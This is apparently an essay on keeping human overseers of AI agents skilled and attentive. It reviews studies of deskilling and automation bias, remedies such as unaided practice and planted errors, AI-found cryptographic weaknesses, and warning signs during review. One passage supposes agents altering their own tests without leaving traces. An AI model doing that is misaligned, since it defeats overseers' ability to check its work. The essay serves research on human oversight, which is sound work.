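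Pilots who spent more of their automated flight thinking about other things often did worse on these mental tasks. Inattention may therefore lead to deskilling, because pilots who follow what the automation is doing still practise some of the thinking. But the study was small and found only a correlation, so it can't establish the cause.

If programming is similar, the engineer will probably still remember how to write a loop after years of reviewing. She is more likely to lose the ability to work out why a payment failed or to keep track of what several systems are doing at once, so a monthly exercise in writing simple functions would train the wrong skill.

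### People who learn with AI

Most of the recent experiments involve people who are new to the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. Some participants solved problems with help from GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to try alone. Participants could skip problems and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty.

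| Last three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

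In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they had done about equally well on the earlier test.

People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results are better explained by less effort or less practice than by the loss of an established skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers makes unaided work feel slower and harder than it did before. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't say whether the effect would last even an hour.

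In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied work closer to the engineer's. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind the library, could read code and could find errors.

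The programmers with access to AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that matters most for oversight. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, but people with AI scored lower at every level of experience. The participants were all new to this library, so the experiment is evidence about never-skilling, not deskilling. The engineer would be in the same position if the agents started using a database she had never worked with, because she would not have learned how it fails from ten years of working on payment code.

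How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were slow. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the percentages are mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

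*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a larger experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their practice grades by 48% but lowered their performance by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm.

Other studies found that AI improved learning. Riva and colleagues report that physics students learned more, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class. In another experiment, ordinary AI tools raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the benefit was still there a week later. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, describes research in which law students used AI early in a task to combine legal materials. The students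 did better when they later worked without AI, which surprised the researchers.

Research on older tools is also a reason to be cautious about predicting that skills will decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They consider it an open question whether AI will be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

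### Three months with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that followed 133 patent lawyers, some expert and some less experienced, at 11 American firms. A random selection of them received an AI drafting tool and training in how to use it. Under the experiment's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), they would use the tool in their daily work as well as in the test tasks.

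In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026), independent lawyers scored patent drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 0.34 would move an average lawyer ahead of about 63% of those without AI. Less experienced lawyers gained the most.

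After three months, everyone also reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI. This task is more informative about oversight, because an overseer mostly has to find problems in work that someone else produced. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that the lawyers who had been using AI did better by 0.32 standard deviations on average. The advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers, who gained 0.45. Juniors, with less than seven years of experience, gained nothing on average, and their scores became more spread out in both directions.

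Three months with AI did not make the experts worse at unaided review, and may have made them better. Perhaps they knew enough to judge the AI's suggestions and learn from the good ones. The juniors produced much better drafts without becoming better reviewers. Autor concluded from this, in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence."

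The result for juniors is very uncertain, however. A Korean account of the experiment, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, 7 of them in the control group. With groups of 17 and 7, an average difference would have to be roughly 0.9 standard deviations to stand out clearly from chance. AI could therefore have helped or harmed the juniors considerably without the experiment detecting it. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole experiment, and Google paid for it and supplied the tool.

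Three months is also short compared with a career. These seniors had learned their profession without AI, like Bainbridge's first generation of operators. The experiment can't show how good a senior lawyer will be after learning with AI from the start.

| Study | People tested | Experts or novices | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on mammograms | 27 radiologists | Both | Automation bias |
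| Colonoscopy without AI | 19 doctors | Experts | Deskilling or inattention |
| Flight simulator | 16 airline pilots | Experts | Deskilling |
| Patent review | Junior and senior lawyers | Both | Deskilling in seniors, never-skilling in juniors |
| New programming library | 52 programmers | Novices with the library | Never-skilling |
| Fractions and reading | 1,222 people online | Not experts | Reduced effort or practice |

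The evidence that wrong advice misleads experts is fairly strong, and there is good evidence that novices can learn less when AI gives them the answers. The evidence that AI causes experts to lose established skills is much weaker, and the patent experiment found evidence against such a loss over three months. A company should therefore protect new reviewers' learning from the first day, and check experienced reviewers' skills instead of assuming they are declining.

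### What might help

The available remedies mostly protect either attention or skill, and few of them have been tested on people who oversee modern AI.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Skill | Indirect | Several hours of lost output a week |
| Brief return to manual control | Attention | A laboratory experiment | Interruptions |
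| Machine failures during training | Attention | A small laboratory experiment | Preparing realistic failures |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Independent judgment | An online experiment | Extra time, and users dislike it |
| The proposals by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi | Both | Varies, and some ideas are new | Staff time and workplace monitoring |

Scheduled work without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill in use. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Practice clearly matters for skill in general, but none of the experiments above compared schedules, so they don't show whether an hour a week is enough. The flight study suggests that practice should focus on diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

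People may also not follow the schedule. In an early pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% still did. They were online workers whom the researchers couldn't watch, and employees may be more conscientious. But a busy engineer has a good reason to let an agent finish her exercise, so the company should switch off the AI tools during practice.

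Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested a brief return to manual control. Their participants monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulation while steering and managing fuel. During the first 40 minutes, they missed most of the automation's failures. Some participants then ran the engine task themselves for 10 minutes before the automation took over again. Afterward, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated.

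Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the break probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what to look for. The same improvement appeared when only people who were monitoring badly had to take control. A company might therefore save time by giving the manual task only to reviewers whose results are slipping. But the experiment covered only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would need to repeat the manual task.

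Letting people experience the machine's failures during training may also help. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, and the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail went on to check more of the evidence before accepting its advice, though they still didn't check everything they should have. Complacency did not always lead people to follow a wrong diagnosis.

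An hour studying real changes whose confident explanations turned out to be false would probably help the engineer much more than a warning that "AI can make mistakes." The examples need to be replaced regularly, or she could learn to distrust only explanations that resemble last year's failures.

Answering first prevents the AI's answer from shaping the overseer's initial judgment. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, such as a delay before the AI's answer appeared. In their experiment with 199 people, the measures reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but people liked them less. The experiment measured decisions made on the spot, so we can't tell from it whether answering first also preserves skill.

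Riva and colleagues suggest requiring an independent answer only from people whose measured competence is below some threshold. This would save experts time, but the mammography results are a reason for caution, because even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. It seems better to base the requirement on the stakes of the case, and require an independent first answer from everyone when a mistake would be serious.

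Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi combine remedies like these into a larger programme for the companies that build AI agents and those that use them. Their proposals fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** ask overseers to commit to a view first, choose whether to see the AI's answer at all, or say what evidence would change their minds.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** limit what agents may do without approval, group related actions for review, and let software check whatever needs no judgment.
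- **Monitoring:** plant known errors, and look for signs that overseers disagree less or have stopped asking for more information.
- **Training:** have overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and teach them to notice when their attention is fading.
- **Scheduling:** require breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long reviews among several people.
- **Roles:** choose overseers with the right expertise, don't let them benefit from approving the output, and remove targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

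Breaks, rotations and planted errors have the advantage that they don't depend on an overseer noticing her own decline. The proposals about roles are also important, because an engineer whose bonus depends on how many changes she approves will probably neglect every other remedy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi drew the list from research in many fields and added some new ideas, but they did not test the programme as a whole. They also acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measurements.

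They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to follow and authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Margondai and colleagues treat that study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis.

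Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that these would help, but point out that an overseer needs skill and attention to use them. A perfect log won't help the engineer if she no longer understands payment failures, or if she has been approving changes for six hours.

### A schedule for the engineer

Suppose the payments company adopts the following schedule. The amounts of time are guesses that the company would have to test.

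| When | What she does | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| For the 40 riskiest changes each week | Records her verdict and confidence before opening the agent's explanation | 40 minutes |
| One hour a week | Reviews five changes with known answers and no AI help, then learns the answers | 1 hour |
| Three hours a week | Traces and repairs payment failures, or builds a small feature, without AI | 3 hours |
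| Two hours every three months | Studies recent cases in which the agents' explanations were wrong | About 10 minutes |

This takes nearly five hours a week. If she still reviewed 200 changes, she would have about ten and a half minutes for each instead of twelve. For her to keep twelve minutes per change, somebody else would have to review about 24 of the 200. The company should reassign those changes openly, because otherwise she'll probably skip the practice in busy weeks.

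The three hours of unaided work should focus on diagnosis. A colleague could break a copy of the payment system, for example by making the bank's replies arrive twice, and have her find the cause. This gives her fast, clear feedback, which ordinary approvals seldom provide. She should also practise on the agents' newer designs, since practising only on familiar code would keep her good at diagnosing code the agents no longer write.

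A new reviewer, like the engineer's junior colleague, needs a different schedule because he is still acquiring the skill she is maintaining. He could approve changes for years without learning how payment code fails, so he should spend much more of his time writing and repairing code. He should also try each problem before asking an AI, and then ask for explanations instead of solutions. The company should let him approve changes alone only after he has passed the same unaided test as the engineer.

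### How the company would know that the schedule is failing

The most useful measure is her hit rate on new flaws that she reviews without AI, compared with her rate before the schedule began. Her performance with AI is a poor substitute. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask for AI help. The researchers' predictions of final, unaided performance, based on that middle period, were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

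Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

tool-removal cost = accuracy with AI now − accuracy without AI now

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with AI − later unaided accuracy after other practice

Suppose the engineer catches 85% of flaws with an AI reviewer's help and 70% without it. She may always have caught 70% alone, so the 15-point drop when the tool is removed doesn't show that she has lost skill. To estimate the transfer effect, the company would need to assign reviewers randomly to different kinds of practice and test them later on cases they hadn't seen. With one engineer, it can only compare her current results with her earlier ones, which can reveal a decline but not prove that AI caused it.

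The weekly hour of known-answer reviews can supply the data. If about half of the five changes each week are flawed, she will review roughly 60 flawed and 60 sound changes in 24 weeks. Suppose her earlier hit rate was 70%. The company could decide in advance to treat catching 35 or fewer of the 60 flawed changes as a warning. If her skill hadn't changed, the chance of a false warning would be about 4%. If her true hit rate had fallen to 50%, the company would have about a 92% chance of noticing.

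With only 20 flawed changes, a warning at 10 or fewer catches would give a similar rate of false warnings but would detect the same decline only about 59% of the time. Even a test with 60 changes would detect a fall to 60% less than half the time. These figures assume the company knows her earlier catch rate exactly. If it had estimated the 70% from only 60 changes, it would detect a fall to 50% about 73% of the time, so it should measure her catch rate thoroughly before she has spent long supervising the agents.

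The company should also track her false alarms and keep the difficulty and the share of flawed changes about the same throughout.

The company should also compare these results with her hit rate on flaws hidden in her ordinary work. That rate will be lower anyway, so the company should track changes in each rate over time. If she misses more hidden flaws but does as well as ever in the weekly hour, she still has the skill and is probably paying less attention, so shorter review sessions or more manual work during the day may help. If both rates fall, the three hours of practice are too few or train the wrong skill, and the company should change the practice and stop relying on the old 70% until a new test supports it.

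## Tracking changes in the world that make experience out of date

Suppose the schedule works, and a year later the engineer traces payment failures as quickly as ever and still catches 70% of the flaws in her weekly test. She could be wrong much more often in her ordinary work, because the cues she relies on may no longer predict what they used to. Kahneman and Klein argued that intuition is trustworthy only in regular surroundings. Practice can't restore that regularity once it has gone.

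### How a cue loses its value

A warning sign is useful if it appears more often in flawed cases than in sound ones:

strength of a cue = share of flawed cases that show it ÷ share of sound cases that show it

Suppose 10% of the changes her human colleagues wrote were flawed, and that 60% of the flawed changes and 15% of the sound ones were untidy. Untidiness was four times as common in flawed changes, so its strength as a cue was 4. An untidy change had about a 31% chance of being flawed, and a tidy one about a 5% chance. Now suppose 10% of the agents' changes are also flawed, but only 5% of their flawed changes and 5% of their sound ones are untidy. The strength falls to 1, so untidiness no longer helps her tell flawed changes from sound ones. A tidy change now has a 10% chance of being flawed. If tidy code still reassures her as much as before, she underestimates that risk by half, even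 though she recognises tidy code as well as she ever did.

In this example, the cue failed because of the system she oversees. AI that other people use can also make a cue fail, even at a company that runs no agents. A long and precise bug report used to be evidence that a customer had spent an hour on a real problem, but anyone can now have AI write one in seconds.

The company can deal with changes caused by its own agents much more easily, because it knows when it installs a new version, can test that version first, and can go back to the old one. Changes caused by AI elsewhere have no release date, and the company can't undo them. To tell which kind of change it faces, the company could test whether a cue still works on two sets of cases with recently confirmed answers, one written by its agents and the other by people working without AI. If the cue fails only on the agents' work, the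 agents are the likely cause. If it fails on both, something outside the company has probably changed.

### A long record of surviving review

People often trust a design because many experts have examined it and found nothing wrong. This is common in cryptography, where nobody can prove that most schemes are secure. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for confirming who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was one of the remaining candidates in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

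Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a serious weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Earlier work had proved that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. One copy of the model rejected this idea too early, but another made it work.

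The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but removed much of HAWK's efficiency advantage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

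*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog post, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Reviewers had therefore left some fairly ordinary possibilities unexplored over two years, probably because few people have the skill and time for this work.

Surviving human review never guaranteed that a scheme was secure. In 2022, people broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST contest, with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. But surviving review used to be stronger evidence of security, because attackers were also people, with roughly the same abilities as the reviewers. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed schemes have a serious weakness and reviewers find 24 of them, so 6 of the 76 surviving schemes are weak. If attackers can find only what reviewers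 can, those 6 weaknesses do little harm. Once attackers with AI can find 5 of the 6, about 7% of the surviving schemes are open to attack, although none of the schemes has changed.

In the same example, researchers could make the cue more reliable by reviewing the 76 surviving schemes with AI as good as the attackers' before attackers can exploit them. This would remove 5 weak schemes and leave 71, of which only 1 is weak. Surviving review by people and by the best AI of July 2026 is much stronger evidence that a scheme is sound, but the review will need repeating when attackers get better models.

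One broken scheme doesn't show how often human review fails, because nobody knows how many others would survive the same scrutiny. For some schemes, a long record of surviving review still seems to be good evidence of security. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, has been a standard since 2001. Anthropic's model sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is far too many to be practical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

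The model nearly missed that result because it relied, as people do, on the cipher's reputation for having been thoroughly studied. In early runs it found nothing, and explained that AES "is the most-studied block cipher in existence". It found the improvement only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. Such a reputation can discourage further checks, which is another reason to record the date of the last one.

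For the payments company, this matters most when a change relies on outside software. The engineer might approve a widely used encryption library because it has gone five years without a serious problem. She should now ask whether anyone has examined it with a recent AI model, and what they found.

### Proofs that look finished

Until recently, a long, polished mathematical manuscript was good evidence that a trained person had worked on it for months and thought it was right. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service at the time. A polished manuscript is therefore no longer good evidence that anyone spent months on the argument.

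OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. Three out of 722 can't be treated as the error rate, because readers had only had a day to find mistakes. The three papers also shared the same error, so counting them separately would exaggerate how much anyone had learned about the other manuscripts.

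The number of attempts also matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If a model solved 350 of 4,000 problems, and 2% of its 3,650 failures produced a convincing but wrong proof, then 73 of its 423 convincing proofs, or 17%, would be wrong. The real share in OpenAI's release may be far lower. But readers who were right to trust convincing proofs when people wrote a few at a time can't assume that proofs picked from thousands of attempts are as reliable.

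About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. "Checked in Lean" is a far better cue than polish, but it too is reliable only under some conditions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra dating from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise and simply supplied the code it had, but a hurried reader may see that code exists and assume the main result was checked.

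The checker can have flaws too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the core of Lean that checks proofs. After two investigations in August, his team strengthened that core and added four independent checkers, one of which has a proof that its method is consistent. Users can now run all of them on the same proof. The team could discover that a cue had weakened and restore it within weeks because someone was looking for failures.

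### Forecasters with good records

An overseer's expectations about AI also come from experience. If last year's agents couldn't alter their own tests without leaving obvious traces, the overseer may not check whether this year's can. Likewise, a company that underestimates how fast AI is improving will schedule its next review too late.

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, may be less reliable advisers on changes in AI, because their skill didn't carry over well to that subject in a 2022 tournament. The tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%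 to what actually happened, while subject experts had given 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green technology.

The four AI questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because one unexpected burst of progress could have made every forecast too low. But later forecasts also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

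Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people, mostly the site's followers, made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on several tests of AI ability, but they expected only about half the revenue that three leading AI companies reached.

| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
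|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| AI solving an open problem like those with a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
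| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by the end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest survey) | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at three AI companies by the end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |

The people who answered the AI Digest survey had to forecast only a year ahead, and the survey gave them recent scores to start from. They also tended to expect rapid progress, but that probably wasn't the main reason they did well, since those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

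Todd's account of his own forecasting mistakes is an example. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. An overseer can make the same correction by asking what the latest systems did last month and giving her older impressions less weight.

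Averages can also hide useful disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. When a company schedules rechecks of its overseers, it would be safer to plan for the forecasts of faster progress, since checking too early wastes only some time.

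### Moral judgment in unfamiliar situations

The engineer can eventually learn whether a payment went through twice, but it is much harder to learn that a moral judgment was wrong. Dai argues that researchers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe, because many of the problems they study in AI, such as distribution shift, probably have human counterparts. People formed their moral intuitions in a fairly narrow range of situations, and even a well-meaning AI system could move them out of that range by giving them new powers and choices faster than they can think them through.

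In Dai's example, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved in the game. The player has to decide whether it is all right to shut it down. The answer might depend on whether the game is saved first, even if nobody plans to resume it, whether the computer could recreate exactly the same creatures from a short string of numbers, and whether another copy of the game with identical creatures is running on the same machine. The player may also have to decide whether to relieve the creatures' suffering. Leaving the game running forever isn't a safe default either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

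Dai wrote that few people have intuitions about such cases that they would trust. He was replying to a commenter who considered gut feelings a safeguard against reasoning. If a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the commenter argued, the feeling that this is wrong should stop us. This is a strong point about familiar wrongs, but it's less helpful for the game, because nobody's feelings developed around creatures that can be paused and copied. Dai came to think that intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other, but he added that both can be wrong in the same direction and that a very persuasive argument might overpower the check. He suggested that cults and Nazism are examples of people already doing this to one another.

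The AI researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic about explicit reasoning, because people can notice when a case is strange and have reasoned well in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai answered that reaching the right answer may take a long time and many friendly discussions, and that only a few people may manage it.

Dai proposed relying on idealised humans, each a complete computer simulation of a person's brain, living with others in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual setting where nobody could manipulate them. An AI system's final goal would be whatever these people would conclude after careful reflection. Nobody has enough computing power to work that out today, so the system would learn from real people in the meantime. If real people's values later became corrupted, the system could stop relying on them once it could work out what the idealised humans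 would say.

Shah objected that he would often trust people who are in a situation more than people reasoning about it from far away. Christiano replied that idealised humans could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment. Shah accepted this and said he had misunderstood the idea, which was to let people have such experiences when they were ready for them. But he still worried that idealised humans would presumably choose not to be tortured, even if that experience mattered for deciding what to do for a real person facing torture. Christiano also mentioned that the setting itself could distort their views. They might conclude that they were in a simulation and change their behaviour, or look after their own interests instead of those of the real people.

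Christiano's reply answers the objection in principle, but a practical version of it remains. Designers can't consult idealised humans, so they would have to rely on an AI system's prediction of what those humans would say, with no correct answers to check it against. A person who is present can at least report what is happening and complain.

Shah hoped that training the people who supervise AI would remove most of these problems. Christiano pointed out that humans have two roles in his approach. Some train the system, and a company can select them, teach them, and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining mistakes. Others use the finished system. Highly trained supervisors can't replace these users, because the purpose is to serve what the users want, including when their values are confused or changing. At the payments company, the engineer could qualify to train the agents by passing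 a test, but nobody can require shopkeepers to pass one before they decide what their business should value.

Christiano also suggested that researchers could help users by studying what corrupts people's values and how to deliberate well. Developers could make AI systems better at helping people clarify what they want. They could also choose default settings that make manipulation less likely. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

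These claims rest mainly on argument, and Dai himself has asked for research on how serious human safety problems are. The game is also an extreme case, and most moral questions that overseers face today, such as how much customer data to collect, resemble questions people have faced before.

### A regular review of cues

For judgments with outcomes that somebody can observe, the company can look for failing cues before they cause much harm. The following procedure is an untested proposal:

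1. List the cues each overseer uses, and why each one should work.
2. Compare each cue with recent outcomes, separately for the agents' work and for work done without AI.
3. Write down when someone last confirmed each cue, and under what conditions.
4. Hold back changes that arrive faster than the results needed to judge them.

Part of the engineer's list might look like this.

| Cue | Last confirmed | What has changed since | New decision |
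|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy code is safer | Before the agents arrived | Agents write tidy code whether or not it works | Ignore it in the agents' code |
| Resending a request is harmless | Before the bank changed its system | The bank now acts on both requests | Treat it as a warning sign |
| The library has survived years of review | Early 2026 | AI finds weaknesses that reviewers missed | Ask for a recent review that used AI |
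| A detailed bug report describes a real problem | 2024 | Anyone can generate one | Ask for steps that reproduce the problem |
| Refunds match the original payments | Last month | Nothing relevant | Keep using it |

The date in the second column matters more than the engineer's years of service. She may have ten years of experience with payment code but only three weeks with the bank's new system, and her answer to a question about duplicate requests depends on those three weeks. When a condition changes, the company should recheck every cue that depends on it without waiting for the next scheduled review.

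The second step needs a fair number of cases. The weekly hour without AI would supply about 60 flawed and 60 sound changes in 24 weeks, provided the company draws them from recent work. If 36 out of 60 flawed changes and 9 out of 60 sound ones were untidy in the past, and only 3 of each are now, the cue has clearly failed. A partial decline is harder to detect. If 24 of the flawed changes and 9 of the sound ones were untidy now, the estimated strength would be 2.7, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 5.2. That range includes the old value of 4, so the company couldn't tell whether the cue had weakened.

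Holding changes back is likely to be the least popular step. Suppose customers take 45 days to dispute a wrong charge, and the company installs a new version of its agents every 14 days. By the time the first disputes about one version arrive, the company is using the version three releases later, so the engineer's experience is always out of date. The company could release new versions less often, or let each new version write only a tenth of the changes until its first results come in. At 200 changes a week, the new version would write about 130 in those 45 days, and if 2% were flawed, that would be only two or three changes. This would limit the damage, but it would teach the engineer very little about the new version's mistakes.

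The same problem has already appeared in research. Anthropic's model took a week to find its attack on the weakened version of AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the model produced one such result a week, they would be about 40 results behind after a year. The two were not cryptographers, and experts might be faster but would probably fall behind too. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because anyone could run it against a small version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the key.

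### When outcomes come too late

The review depends on outcomes, so it works worst where they are slow to appear, hidden or irreversible. A check in June 2026 would have found no sign that anyone could break HAWK, so the cue would have passed. The review also can't cover cues the engineer doesn't know she uses.

A run of good results is weak evidence of safety when one failure would be a disaster. Suppose a company has made 20 similar decisions to release a powerful system, and none has led to serious harm. Even if the decisions were truly alike and all their results were known, the chance of disaster per decision could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the systems have become more capable each time, the earlier decisions may be even weaker evidence about the next one.

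In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Identifying the best short-term forecasters therefore gave little help in deciding whose long-term judgment to trust. For the creatures in Dai's game, even waiting until 2100 might not settle who was right.

When a failure would be irreversible, designers can try to make it happen earlier and on a smaller scale. NIST invites people to attack its candidates before anyone depends on them, and HAWK's designers had published a weakened version for people to practise on. As a result, the discovery led to a withdrawn proposal rather than stolen keys. The payments company could likewise have AI attack a copy of its system before each release, and count every successful attack as an outcome for the engineer to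 learn from. This would catch only failures that somebody can stage, so it would miss a gradual change in what users value.

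## Noticing during the work that an overseer is out of range

The engineer may pass every test in March and still receive a change in June that she can't judge. The company needs warning signs that appear while she works, before anyone knows how the change turned out. It could routinely record five such signs.

| Signal | How to calculate it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
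| Novelty score | Distance from the new case to the most similar past cases | Cases that look unlike anything she has reviewed | Cases that look familiar but work differently |
| Disagreement | Share of cases on which two reviewers, working separately, differ | Ambiguous cases, or one careless reviewer | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Speed and approval rate | Comparison with her usual figures for similar cases | Rushing, or a change in how strict she is | Careful reviews that reach the wrong answer |
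| Known-answer items over time | Running count of planted flaws she misses | A lasting decline | Kinds of flaw that nobody plants |
| "I can't judge this" | Share of cases she declines | Gaps she knows about | Gaps she doesn't know about |

### How new is this case?

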